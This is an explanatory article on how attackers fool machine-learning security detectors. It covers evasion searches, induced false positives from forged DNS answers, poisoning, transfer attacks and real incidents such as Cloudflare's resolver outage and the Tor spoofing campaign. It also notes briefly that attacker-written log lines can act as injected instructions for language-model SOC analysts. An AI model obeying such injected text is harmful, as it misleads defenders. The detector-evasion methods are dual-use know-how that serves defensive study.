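# How attackers deceive AI-based security systems, and what people must anticipate and decide

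## How an AI-based security system reaches a decision, and where an attacker can reach it

An AI-based security system uses a learned model to judge whether computer activity is hostile, and may act on that judgement. It may monitor network traffic, incoming mail, files, or logs of user activity. Older security software relies on signatures, which are patterns that a person writes for each known attack. A learned model gets its patterns from examples, so it can sometimes catch an attack that nobody has described yet. The drawback is that much of the model's data, during training and afterwards, comes from people the organisation does not control, including attackers.

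In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of organisations reported that they had adopted AI for cybersecurity, mostly to detect phishing (52%), respond to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and analyse user behaviour (40%). "AI" in such a figure can mean very different systems. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards agency, notes that some organisations have only basic machine learning for pattern detection, while others are exploring generative AI. Research is similarly varied. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies and describes classifiers that suppress false alarms, models that rank alerts by urgency, models that combine scattered alerts into one account of an attack, and large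 language models that summarise incidents and draft response plans.

### The path of one DNS answer

The simplest way to see where an outsider gets in is to follow one event, such as a DNS answer. DNS, the Domain Name System, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. When someone opens a web page, their laptop sends a query to a server called a DNS resolver, which looks up the address and sends back an answer. Suppose an office uses a resolver run by its internet provider, so queries leave the building and answers come in from outside.

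DNS messages usually travel as single packets without a handshake, and the sender fills in the source address. An attacker can therefore send the office packets with the resolver's address as their source, if the attacker's own network doesn't block them. Sending data under a forged source address or identity is called spoofing. The laptop will normally discard such an answer because it matches no query the laptop made, but a security system that passively monitors the traffic may still count it.

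In the collection step, the system obtains its copy of the event. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual layout, in which the router at the edge of the network forwards incoming traffic to the detector, which scores each event and labels it hostile or harmless. Outsiders choose nearly everything that arrives there, including each packet's content, size, timing and claimed sender. Logs can also contain text that outsiders supply. A web server may record whatever browser name a visitor's software sends, and a login page may record the user name that somebody typed.

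Attackers can also exploit the way a system collects data. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that a network monitor has to predict what the receiving machine will do with each packet. If the monitor accepts a packet that the machine discards, its record no longer matches what the machine processed, and an attacker can cause this mismatch deliberately. All four commercial products they tested were vulnerable. Those products used signatures, but a learned model that reads the same copied packets has the same problem.

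The software then converts the packet into input for the model. For a network detector, this input is usually a set of features, which are numbers that summarise an exchange, such as how long it lasted and how many bytes went each way. Many detectors use only these summaries because encryption hides the content. For the DNS answer, useful features might be its size and the number of answers from the same address in the past minute. An attacker can change these numbers only by changing the traffic from which the software calculates them, for instance by programming malware to pause between messages so that the connection lasts longer.

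That restriction affects how to interpret the experiments. A researcher can edit a table of features in seconds and may create a combination that no real traffic could produce. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors in industrial networks, concludes from earlier work that changing features directly reveals little about what an attacker can achieve with real packets. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed the attacks published up to March 2021 and found few that assumed a realistic setting.

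Next, the model turns the features into a score, for example between 0 and 1. A supervised classifier bases the score on what it learned from examples labelled hostile or harmless, while an anomaly detector scores how far the activity is from what it learned as normal. The software then labels anything that scores at or above a threshold as hostile. Outsiders can seldom change the model itself, and an attacker who could would already control the defence and would not need subtle tricks.

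The organisation decides what the system does after it labels something hostile. The system may only raise an alert, or it may make an automatic response, an action that it takes without a person's approval, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine. Commercial products could already shut down connections and change router filters in 1998, and Ptacek and Newsham warned then that attackers could trick such countermeasures into acting against legitimate use. In the example office, that would mean blocking the resolver. An outsider can't control the response directly, but can trigger it and often observe it. If a connection suddenly drops, the attacker can guess fairly well how the detector labelled it.

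Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors them and responds to attacks. Tier 1 analysts review each alert and close or escalate it, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intrusions that may not have raised an alert. They work largely from a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs and alerts from the whole organisation. SOCs want software to help read alerts largely because only a small fraction turn out to be real attacks.

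Security teams increasingly use a language-model analyst, a large language model that reads alerts and logs and labels them, summarises them or recommends a response. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh and Fevzi, 2025) surveys its uses in log analysis, alert triage and detection. Newer versions look for evidence themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a test in which the system starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM before it decides. Such a model largely skips the conversion into features. A log line can reach it more or less as an outsider wrote it, and because the model's instructions are also text, it may mistake the log line for an instruction.

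Finally, the system stores the event with its score and label. Words that an attacker put into a log line on Monday can still be there when someone searches the logs on Friday. Many organisations also retrain their detector on stored data, because a model of last year's normal traffic becomes outdated as offices change their software, staff and habits.

Overlapping groups of researchers differ on how much this last step helps an attacker. *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues, 2019) states that periodic retraining makes attacks easier. The 2021 paper accepts that an intruder who generates traffic inside the network may gain indirect influence over the training data, but it calls the strategy unfeasible unless the intruder can also read that data, since otherwise they cannot know which samples the retraining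 used. That argument seems right for an attacker who needs certainty or a precise result, but too strong for one who is willing to send a lot of traffic without knowing whether it will work, especially if the system retrains on everything it has labelled harmless.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A false positive is harmless activity that the detector labels hostile, and a false negative is hostile activity that it labels harmless. The table shows eight events with invented scores and what happens to each at three thresholds.

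| Event | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop looks up a news site | harmless | 0.05 | correct | correct | correct |
| Employee uploads a large file | harmless | 0.20 | correct | correct | correct |
| Thief uses a stolen password in office hours | hostile | 0.35 | correct | false negative | false negative |
| Nightly backup runs | harmless | 0.45 | false positive | correct | correct |
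| Burst of DNS answers on a busy morning | harmless | 0.62 | false positive | correct | correct |
| Malware contacts its operator every hour | hostile | 0.70 | correct | correct | false negative |
| Administrator scans for outdated machines | harmless | 0.78 | false positive | false positive | correct |
| Thousands of password guesses in a minute | hostile | 0.93 | correct | correct | correct |

Ndichu and colleagues define the false-positive rate for alerts as the number of harmless items labeled hostile divided by the total number of harmless items. Here, raising the threshold lowers that rate from 3/5 to 1/5 to 0, but it raises the false-negative rate, the share of hostile events that the detector misses, from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3. No threshold classifies all eight events correctly, because the administrator's scan scores higher than the malware. Only a better model or better features could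 reverse that order.

The best threshold depends on what happens when the system labels something hostile. Three false positives may be tolerable if each takes an analyst a minute to check, but not if each cuts a machine off the network. This trade-off is difficult in security, which needs very low rates of both false positives and false negatives. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, says that trying to meet all these demands together makes models susceptible to attack.

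### Why an attacker is different from bad luck

Suppose that a vendor reports a false-negative rate of 0.1%. The figure is an average over the hostile events in the vendor's test. Write $e(x) = 1$ when the detector gets event $x$ wrong and $e(x) = 0$ when it gets it right. The vendor has estimated

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[e(x)],$$

the expected error when events come from some fixed mix $P$. An attacker does not draw events from $P$. They need a single $x$ with $e(x) = 1$ among the events that they are able to produce and that still serve their purpose. Once they have found it they can use it again and again, and against that attacker the detector's miss rate is close to 100%, while the vendor's 0.1% remains perfectly true of the vendor's test.

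The defender can move the threshold, which affects every event in the table, while the attacker can pick one event and change its score. With the threshold at 0.65, an attacker who wants to hide the malware has to lower its score from 0.70 to 0.64, perhaps by making it call out at irregular intervals. An attacker who wants to set off an alarm can add spoofed answers to the busy morning's DNS traffic, and needs to raise its score by only 0.03.

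The search is limited because malware must still work after the change and some values are impossible. Apruzzese and colleagues note, for example, that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes. Every trial also sends more suspicious traffic past the defences, so a careful attacker spreads the trials over days or weeks. Blacklight, a defence discussed in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, recognises the series of nearly identical inputs that such a search produces, often within a handful of queries.

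But the attacker can search outside the victim's network. They can build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try those on the real detector, since inputs that fool one model often fool another. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats the conclusion of an older survey by Biggio and Roli that evasion and poisoning remain fundamentally unsolved, though many individual attacks may still be hard to carry out.

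### What attackers want, and how much they know

Most research concerns attackers who want a false negative, meaning that the detector labels their attack harmless. Changing an attack to achieve this is usually called evasion. Other attackers deliberately trigger a false alarm, called an induced false positive, which can provoke a response that harms the defender, such as the blocked resolver. Poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which a system learns, is slower and takes effect only after the system has learned from the bad data. Attackers may also target the people who rely on the software. Ptacek and Newsham already mention intruders who feed the system false information to distract staff from the real attack or to frame someone else for it.

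Researchers have given these aims very unequal attention. In 2019 Apruzzese and colleagues found no specific studies of attacks that make a working detector useless without tampering with its training, for example by causing a spike of false alarms. This gap probably reflects what researchers chose to measure more than what attackers can do, since the warning about countermeasures was already two decades old.

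The standard categories don't fit induced false positives very well either. NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they disrupt access to the AI system (availability), make it produce the outputs the attacker wants (integrity) or extract private information from it (privacy). An attacker who gets the office's resolver blocked has violated the detector's integrity, but the office loses the availability of the resolver, not of the AI system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor that NIST released for comment in November 2026, still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on agentic systems, which can take actions of their own.

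Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about a model. With full ("white-box") access, an attacker knows its structure, parameters and training data, and can calculate which small change lowers the score most. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case. An attacker who can only query the model submits events and observes the labels or scores. An attacker with neither kind of access has to guess, but can usually make an informed guess because network detectors resemble one another and an expert can predict many of their features.

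NIST uses "black-box" for attacks by people who know little or nothing about the model, whether or not they can query it, and calls these attacks the most practical. That is plausible for a model that a cloud provider offers to the public. For a detector inside a company, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that even querying is hard, because the verdicts appear on an administrator's console that the attacker cannot see. They allow for exceptions when the attacker gets into the console or its logs, buys the same product and experiments on that copy, or faces a system whose automatic blocking reveals its verdicts. In the case they consider most realistic, the attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data.

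Their model assumes an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden. An outsider who wants to provoke a response can probably get feedback more easily. If the attack causes an outage that people outside the office can notice, the outsider can tell it worked without access to a console, and the more the defence does automatically, the sooner they find out.

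## When DNS answers are mistaken for an attack

A DNS resolver sends a steady stream of packets from one address to constantly changing destination ports, and a detector that examines only incoming traffic can mistake this for a port scan. A port is a number in a packet that tells the receiving machine which program the packet is for. People looking for a way into a network send packets to hundreds of ports to learn which ones programs are using. Detectors often look for such scans by counting the different ports that one outside address contacts within a short time.

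When a laptop looks up a name, it sends a query from a temporary port to port 53 on the resolver. The answer comes back from port 53 to the temporary port, and the next query normally uses a different one. In *ISP DNS server is UPD port scanning my DNS server?*, Dan (2003) posted an alarm log that appeared to show his internet provider's resolver attacking ports 30180, 30182, 30184 and so on up to 30194. Someone replied that the traffic was harmless, because his own DNS server was forwarding many queries to the provider and the sensor was counting the answers as a scan.

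Port numbers can mislead a detector in other ways too. Banlan (2003) kept getting alarms about TFTP, an old file-transfer protocol that uses port 69, because a client had sent its DNS query from that port and the answer went back there. People make similar mistakes without any software. A writer on a site run by the training organisation SANS describes complaints about "attacks on port 53/UDP" as an old favourite, since the supposed attacks are answers to the complainers' own queries. (UDP is the protocol that carries most DNS messages.)

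### The arithmetic of a busy morning

Suppose that 400 machines in the office each send the resolver 10 lookups a minute. The resolver then returns

$$400 \times 10 = 4{,}000$$

answers a minute. The office's router lets all the machines share one public address and gives each query its own port on that address. A detector outside the router therefore records one outside address contacting thousands of ports on one target. If the router picks at random from about 64,500 ports, the 4,000 answers reach about 3,880 different ones. With a scan alarm set at 100 ports a minute, that is almost 39 times the limit, and the count passes 100 in about a second and a half. Ten machines would be enough to reach the limit within a minute.

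The result depends heavily on where the counting happens. A detector inside the router that counted ports separately for each laptop would find only 10 a minute and raise no alarm. A learned anomaly detector might also do better than the fixed limit, because after a few weeks it would have learned that 4,000 answers a minute is normal. It could still raise a false alarm on the day the office changes its provider or adds another hundred people.

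Matching answers to queries is a better remedy than ignoring everything that comes from port 53. Senders choose their own source port, so a detector that ignored port 53 would miss a real scan sent from it. When a query leaves, the software records the resolver's address, the temporary port and the 16-bit identification number that every DNS query carries. When an answer matches a record, the software deletes that record, and the detector counts only the answers that match none. Firewalls have long done something like this. In *UDP Port Sweep*, a thread on a Cisco forum, a user asked why a sensor could not track requests and responses as the company's PIX firewall did, but never got an explanation.

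With matching, most of the 4,000 answers are paired with queries and no longer count toward the limit. The detector has to delete old query records after a few seconds to avoid running out of memory, so answers that arrive later stay unmatched. If 1% are late, 40 a minute remain, comfortably below the limit. At 2.5%, the count would reach 100 again. Matching also works only if the detector recorded the queries. Ptacek and Newsham note that an overloaded monitor drops packets, and that an attacker can overload it deliberately with traffic that is expensive to process or that fills its memory. They were concerned with missed attacks, but a monitor that drops outgoing queries will also find genuine answers that match no recorded query.

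### Forged answers in the resolver's name

In the same example, an attacker on the internet knows or guesses which resolver the office uses and sends 150 packets to the office's public address in one minute. Each packet looks like a DNS answer, with the resolver's address and port 53 as its source, but none matches a query. The table compares three ways of counting against the same limit of 100 a minute.

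| What the detector counts | Ordinary morning | With 150 forged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ports that one outside address contacts | about 3,880, false alarm | about 4,020, alarm |
| The same, ignoring traffic from port 53 | 0, no alarm | 0, no alarm |
| Answers that match no query | 40, no alarm | 190, alarm |

The third method is the most accurate, and it correctly labels these packets as hostile, because nobody asked for them and someone sent them with hostile intent. The mistake comes afterwards, when the software assumes that the source address identifies the sender and an automatic response blocks that address. The label is an induced false positive when it is applied to the resolver.

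The block drops everything from the resolver's address, including the genuine answers. People in the office may not notice at once, because open connections continue and machines cache recent lookups for a while. Then web pages, mail and other services begin to fail whenever a machine needs to look up a name that is not in its cache. A second resolver helps only until the attacker forges that address too. If the block expires after an hour, the attacker can renew it with another 150 packets, perhaps 15 kilobytes in total.

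Better training may not help. An anomaly detector trained on months of traffic with almost no unmatched answers could give a high score to far fewer than 150 of them. An outsider needs to add fewer unmatched answers to trigger a high score when normal traffic is more regular.

Ptacek and Newsham warned in 1998 that an attacker can exploit countermeasures by choosing forged addresses to do the most damage, such as cutting off all of a network's DNS servers.

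They also explain why the damage depends on the kind of response. A system that only closes individual TCP connections can interrupt legitimate ones, but it can't easily disrupt a whole network unless the network relies on a particular connection, such as one through which routers exchange routes. A system that rewrites router filters to block an address completely is more effective against real attackers, but it also does more harm when someone deceives it. A router can hold only so many filters, so an attacker may also use up the space with fake attacks, leaving no room for a filter against a real one. They argue these points but didn't test them by forging a resolver's address to see whether a product would block it. Their experiments used TCP traffic to find out how monitors reconstruct a connection.

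### What a source check can prove

The office can do little by itself to check that the resolver really sent the packets before blocking it. Its router can reject a packet that arrives from outside with an inside source address, but it can't detect a forged resolver address this way, because genuine and forged packets from outside addresses arrive over the same line.

The network where the forged packet starts is better placed to block it, since the operator knows which addresses its customers have. But an attacker needs access to only one network that lets forged packets out. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (Nadler and Brodt, 2021) cites a measurement that 30.5% of autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the internet, do not block them.

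A TCP handshake provides stronger evidence. The caller sends an opening packet, the other machine replies with a number that is hard to predict, and the caller must acknowledge that number. Someone who forges a source address normally never receives the reply and can't continue. A completed handshake therefore shows that the caller can receive traffic sent to that address, but not that the owner of the address is responsible, because an intruder may be using the owner's machine. The detector also has to follow the handshake correctly. Ptacek and Newsham note that if it accepts TCP data without a handshake, an attacker can forge TCP attacks as easily as any other kind.

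Ordinary DNS has no handshake, so the only check on an answer's sender is whether the answer matches a query. To match, the sender must have known or guessed both the port and the identification number, which have about 4.2 billion combinations. A match is therefore decent evidence against a blind guess, though researchers have found ways to narrow down the combinations. An answer that does not match is almost no evidence of who sent it, since it may come from an attacker or from the resolver answering late or twice. In the example, the block is based entirely on answers that did not match.

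The office could encrypt its DNS traffic, so that the resolver proves its identity with a certificate, and then discard every plain DNS packet from outside without counting it. But if the old scan detector is still running and blocks the resolver's address, the encrypted connection fails too. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify a countermeasure, because anyone can forge them blindly. This is a reason to limit what a system may block without a person's approval.

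### How Cloudflare blocked its own resolver

The best-known outage of this type happened by accident, at the resolver's end. On 31 May 2018, Cloudflare's own defences made its public resolver at the address 1.1.1.1 unreachable worldwide. Majkowski (2018), in *Today we mitigated 1.1.1.1*, the company's account from the same day, says that Cloudflare, not an attacker, caused the outage.

The defence, called Gatebot, protects Cloudflare and its customers against floods of traffic and was intervening hundreds of times a day. It has three stages. The first collects live traffic measurements from around the world and detects attacks. The second, which Majkowski calls the most complicated, combines information from several internal systems to choose a countermeasure. The third applies the countermeasure at the edge of Cloudflare's network.

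The fault was in the second stage, where Gatebot chose a countermeasure. To do this, it had to check whether the address under apparent attack belonged to Cloudflare and whether it served DNS. Gatebot had been reading its list of Cloudflare's addresses from a file built into the software, and someone had manually added an exception to that file for the public resolver's two address ranges. In the simplified code that Majkowski prints, Gatebot takes no DNS countermeasure for an address missing from the list, so the exception presumably kept the resolver's ranges off it.

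On 31 May engineers replaced the file with the Provision API, a newer internal service that could supply the addresses on request. They wanted to remove hand-written special cases and did not carry this one over. Once the new code was running, the system classified the resolver's traffic as an attack and applied DNS countermeasures to both ranges.

Majkowski says the outage lasted 17 minutes, but the times he gives, 17:58 to 18:13 UTC, are 15 minutes apart. He blames insufficient testing of the change. His post describes automated rules and mentions no learned model, so it can't show how such a model would have behaved. It does show how much can depend on one exception. The resolver was receiving traffic that Gatebot would treat as an attack, and the file that recorded this traffic as normal looked like something to clean up.

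Cloudflare could recognise its mistake quickly because it ran both the defence and the resolver. In the office example, the defence and the resolver belong to different organisations. The provider would find its resolver working normally, while the office's log would record the resolver as an attacker.

### Forged verdicts

Some security products themselves depend on DNS to identify threats. An anti-malware program that finds an unfamiliar file may compute a short fingerprint of it, put the fingerprint into a domain name and look that name up. The vendor's server returns an address that stands for an instruction, such as "delete this file". The method is fast, and it works on networks that allow little other traffic out. In DNS logs from November 2020, Nadler and Brodt found 55 services that appeared to work this way. They chose five with public documentation, which together received about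 108 million queries a day from at least 2.85 million machines.

The researchers then tried to deceive three products. Their attacking machine sat between the protected computer and the internet, intercepted each DNS lookup and returned an answer they chose. The harmless files were ten new Office documents, and the malicious ones were samples that the product being tested already recognised. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the product's decision on every file.

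In the demonstrations, forged answers made Nessus, a scanner that reports on malware, list all the legitimate files as malicious. McAfee's product normally deleted a particular Trojan, but after a forged answer it reported nothing and left the file in place. The researchers' summary also reports results beyond these demonstrations. Forged answers suppressed detection in all three products tested, and they caused false alerts in Nessus and a client for Team Cymru's malware registry, but not in McAfee's product.

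McAfee probably resisted false alerts because the program requests a second, encrypted record when the first answer is "delete". If that record is altered or fails to arrive, the program leaves the file alone. This prevents a forger from getting a harmless document deleted, but it also lets an attacker protect malware by interfering with just one message. The vendor has to decide whether the product should keep or delete a file when this check fails, and McAfee chose to keep it.

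The protected machine accepts the forged packets here because they match a query, unlike those in the office example, which are useful because they match none. The most thorough attack requires a position on the path between the machine and its resolver, such as a compromised machine on the same local network. Attackers elsewhere can sometimes insert a false answer for a particular file, but not for every file. None of these attackers has to understand how the vendor judges files, because the deception affects only the delivery of the verdict, so a very accurate learned model on the vendor's server would be just as exposed.

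To fix this, the vendor can authenticate its answers, either by signing them so that the program on the user's machine can verify their source, or by sending them over an encrypted connection. Signing keeps the speed of DNS but still lets an eavesdropper see which files a machine is checking. After the researchers reported the problem, McAfee said it intended to move to encrypted web requests, while Team Cymru planned to offer those alongside plain DNS for older clients.

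### Security services that look like data theft

The odd-looking lookups of anti-malware programs also cause trouble for learned detectors. Malware can smuggle data out of a network by encoding it in domain names. For example, it might turn a stolen card number into a string of letters and look up that string under a domain the thief owns, which sends the query to the thief's server. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) presents a detector for this that blocks a suspicious domain indefinitely.

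For each domain, their software calculates six features from the past few hours of queries:

- how random the characters in the names are
- what share of the queries ask for ordinary addresses
- what share of the names are unique
- how many different names there are
- how long they are on average
- how much of each name is a readable English word

The model is an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to examples that end up alone after few splits. The researchers trained it on one day of traffic from resolvers run by Akamai, a large network company, and assumed this day had no attacks. They set the threshold so that the model would flag about one domain in 50,000.

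The detector caught all four simulated attacks added to the traffic, including an imitation of the malware that stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. Over the remaining six days, it also flagged 18 legitimate domains. Twelve belonged to security services, among them the lookup domains of Sophos, McAfee, ESET and Nessus. The detector had correctly found domains that carry data inside DNS queries, but none of its features could show whether the users wanted them to do so.

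Only eighteen domains were wrongly flagged in six days, with at most one new error a day after the first two days, but the error rate doesn't reflect how much more important some domains are than others. In the logs from November 2020, about 2.6 million machines a day used McAfee's service alone. If a network's detector blocked that service's domain, McAfee programs on the network would not get the second answer they need before deleting a file, and the later tests suggest they would leave malware in place, even with no attacker interfering. Nadler and colleagues recommend that an expert put legitimate services on an allow list before automatic blocking begins.

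These errors were accidental, but an attacker might be able to cause them deliberately. The model judges a domain by the queries that users send, so someone who can make machines in the network look up hundreds of long, random names under a legitimate domain can change that domain's features. The researchers did not test this. They do acknowledge that if malware sends its data through a compromised legitimate domain, blocking that domain will also block legitimate queries.

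### Deliberate cases

The clearest record of someone using forged addresses to provoke a defence comes from the Tor network, which hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteer-run servers called relays. In autumn 2024 an attacker sent packets to machines across the internet, forging the source addresses so that the packets appeared to come from Tor relays. The packets went to port 22, which SSH uses for remote logins. The first complaints arrived on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). Hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner received automated abuse reports, and a few relays went offline for a time.

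The attacker seems to have chosen recipients for how they would react. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) says the packets went specifically to honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers) and to networks whose detection systems send abuse complaints, sometimes automatically. It describes the traffic as an attempt to guess SSH passwords, whereas gus mentions only forged opening packets. Gus's account is more plausible, because a login requires a completed handshake, which a forger normally can't manage. Some of the complaints must therefore have been based on connections that nobody completed. One relay operator, in the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, received a complaint about nine attempts over two days.

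The relay operators had better evidence than the people complaining about them. A machine that receives an opening packet usually replies to the apparent sender. CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions* reports that relay operators noticed replies to connections they had not opened. An operator who responded to gus counted 431 such packets at one relay and 66 at another, and none at machines that had never run a relay. The second relay had started after the Tor Project announced that the source of the forged packets was shut down, so the operator concluded that the forging was continuing. A resolver's operator could look for the same kind of replies, but they do not reach the office that is about to block the resolver.

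In a similar episode in April 2019, someone faked scans from IP addresses belonging to Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and SunTrust. CyberScoop's *Someone is spoofing big bank IP addresses* quotes the founder of GreyNoise, a company that maps internet traffic, saying many people were convinced the banks' addresses were malicious. GreyNoise guessed that the aim was to disrupt security staff and products.

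The report closest to the office example is also the most doubtful. In *Snort security issue bug within tcp/UDP scan detection blocking tool DoS event* (2023), a home user named Lee wrote that an intruder repeatedly scanned his network while forging the address of Google's public resolver, 8.8.8.8. The detection program Snort then blocked the resolver, which cut off his lookups. Another participant objected that the blocks in Lee's screenshots came from lists of disreputable addresses, not from scans. The project closed the report as "Not a Bug" and advised him to put the addresses on a pass list. Lee replied that anyone could then scan him freely by forging an address on the list. That is true if the list exempts addresses from detection, but if it only prevents blocking, Snort would still raise an alarm.

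Accidental alarms also continue. In December 2025, a home user, txz28, reported in *Unifi Intrusion Prevention Flagging* that a program that compares DNS server speeds had set off his intrusion prevention system. The test still finished because he had set the system to notify him without blocking anything.

None of these accounts mentions a learned model, and there seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately using forged traffic to make a learned detector block a service that the detector's owner needed. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that this has never happened, because a team that finds its resolver blocked will probably lift the block, add an exception and record a configuration error. Vendors also seldom say whether a block came from a learned score or a fixed rule. The attack works because the response relies on the source address being genuine, regardless of how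 the detector reached its score. Nobody appears to have measured how many forged answers it would take to make a learned detector cut off a resolver.

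## Making an attack look harmless to the detector

In evasion, an attacker changes an attack so that the detector labels it harmless, whereas an attacker who forges DNS answers to get a resolver blocked wants the detector to raise an alarm. An evasive attack must still work after the change, and studies differ greatly in how strictly they enforce this.

Evasion is a search with constraints. The software calculates a list of features, $x$, from the original attack, and the attacker looks for a change to those features, $\delta$ (delta), that solves

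$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x+\delta)<\tau \quad\text{and}\quad x+\delta\in W.$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ (tau) is its threshold, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change. $W$ is the set of feature lists that working versions of the attack can produce.

Researchers look for small changes partly because the method comes from image recognition, where a person shouldn't notice that the picture was altered. Nobody looks at network features that way, so a real attacker can often accept a large change if it stays inside $W$. But published formulas often leave $W$ out. *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues) omits it, for example, although it also reports a test that limited the attacker to traffic attributes that can realistically change.

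A toy detector with two features shows how much $W$ can matter. Suppose it looks for malware that contacts its operator, using the regularity of the contacts, $r$, and the share of bytes that leave the network, $u$. Both range from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$s = 0.6r + 0.4u.$$

The malware has $r=0.9$ and $u=0.4$, so it scores $0.54+0.16=0.70$. With the threshold at 0.65, the attacker has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.05. The smallest change lowers both features in proportion to their weights, $r$ by about 0.058 and $u$ by about 0.038. An attacker who can change only the timing must lower $r$ by about 0.083.

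Now suppose the malware stops being useful if $r$ falls below 0.85, because the operator needs regular contact, or if $u$ falls below 0.38, because it has files to steal. The lowest score that a working version can reach is

$$0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.38=0.662,$$

which is still above the threshold. This detector catches every working version, even if the attacker knows both weights. A researcher who edits the two numbers directly would still report a successful evasion.

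### Rows of numbers, packets and programs

Real detectors use more features, and those features depend on one another. In *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection*, Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues list the rules the features must follow in a detector that summarises the first 16 packets of a connection. The client's packets and the server's packets must add up to 16. The average packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest, and the total number of bytes must equal 16 times the average. The traffic can't change direction more than twice for each packet from the side that sent fewer.

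Malware that sends one more packet within those 16 therefore changes the packet count, byte total, average size and perhaps the number of direction changes at once. Unlike a researcher who edits a table of features, the attacker can't choose these values separately.

An attacker also controls only one side of a network connection. *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier studies for assuming that the attacker can edit traffic after the defender has captured it. An intruder who has taken over one ordinary account normally can't change another machine's packets or the defender's stored copies.

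Attackers can usually change program files more freely. Malware has to keep the instructions it needs, but its author can often add unused text to the end of the file. The detector may read that text even though it doesn't affect what the malware does.

### Full access, queries and substitute models

With full access, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each feature. For the toy detector the gradient is (0.6, 0.4) everywhere, but for a neural network it changes from point to point. The fast gradient sign method calculates it once and moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that should help the attacker. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within a limit. When Elizalde and colleagues tried to pass malicious traffic off as ordinary web traffic, the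 single-step method succeeded 18% of the time and the repeated-step method 99.9%. They did not require the altered traffic to obey all the rules above.

An attacker who can only send events and read their scores can estimate the gradient. In the toy example, raising $r$ by 0.01 gives a score of 0.706 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.694. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives the weight, 0.6. This takes two queries per feature, so an attacker facing a detector with 28 features would need 56 queries for one estimate. The search may need many estimates, which increases the risk of discovery. An attacker who sees only the label has to find the boundary by trial and error, which usually takes even more queries.

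In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the changes on a substitute model, which doesn't have to match the real detector exactly. In the toy example, if the substitute had learned weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the attacker might lower both features by 0.06. The real score would then fall from 0.70 to 0.64, which is low enough to pass as harmless.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report on military systems by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method to attack a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time on unaltered pictures.

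| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's structure | 10% |
| The structure only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Without that knowledge, this attacker did only ten percentage points worse. But the researchers could change any pixel, and they warn that results may vary from case to case. Network detectors may be harder to attack this way. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, write that attacks often fail to transfer on network traffic because the features and their dependencies differ between data sets.

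Elizalde and colleagues got better results for the attacker when they tested changes developed against their neural network on a second type of model, a random forest. Up to about 80% of the altered samples passed as ordinary web traffic, but only 30–35% passed as harmless encrypted DNS. Both models used the same features from the same data collection, and an outsider would struggle to match that setup for a company's internal traffic.

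### How much survives when the attack has to work

In a DNS amplification attack, the attacker sends queries to DNS servers with the victim's address forged as the sender's, and the servers flood the victim with answers much larger than the queries. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Create DNS Amplification Attacks*, Mathews, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network that detected these floods with 98–99% accuracy, then altered its inputs with two existing algorithms.

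One algorithm, taken from image recognition, fooled the detector 67.63% of the time. It set packet features to zero, a change of 200% on the researchers' measure, which is the maximum for a positive number. It is hard to see how such a packet could take part in an attack. The other algorithm, TextAttack, makes small changes to words. The researchers turned digits into letters, let TextAttack alter the letters, and turned them back. This fooled the detector every time, with an average change of 24.95%.

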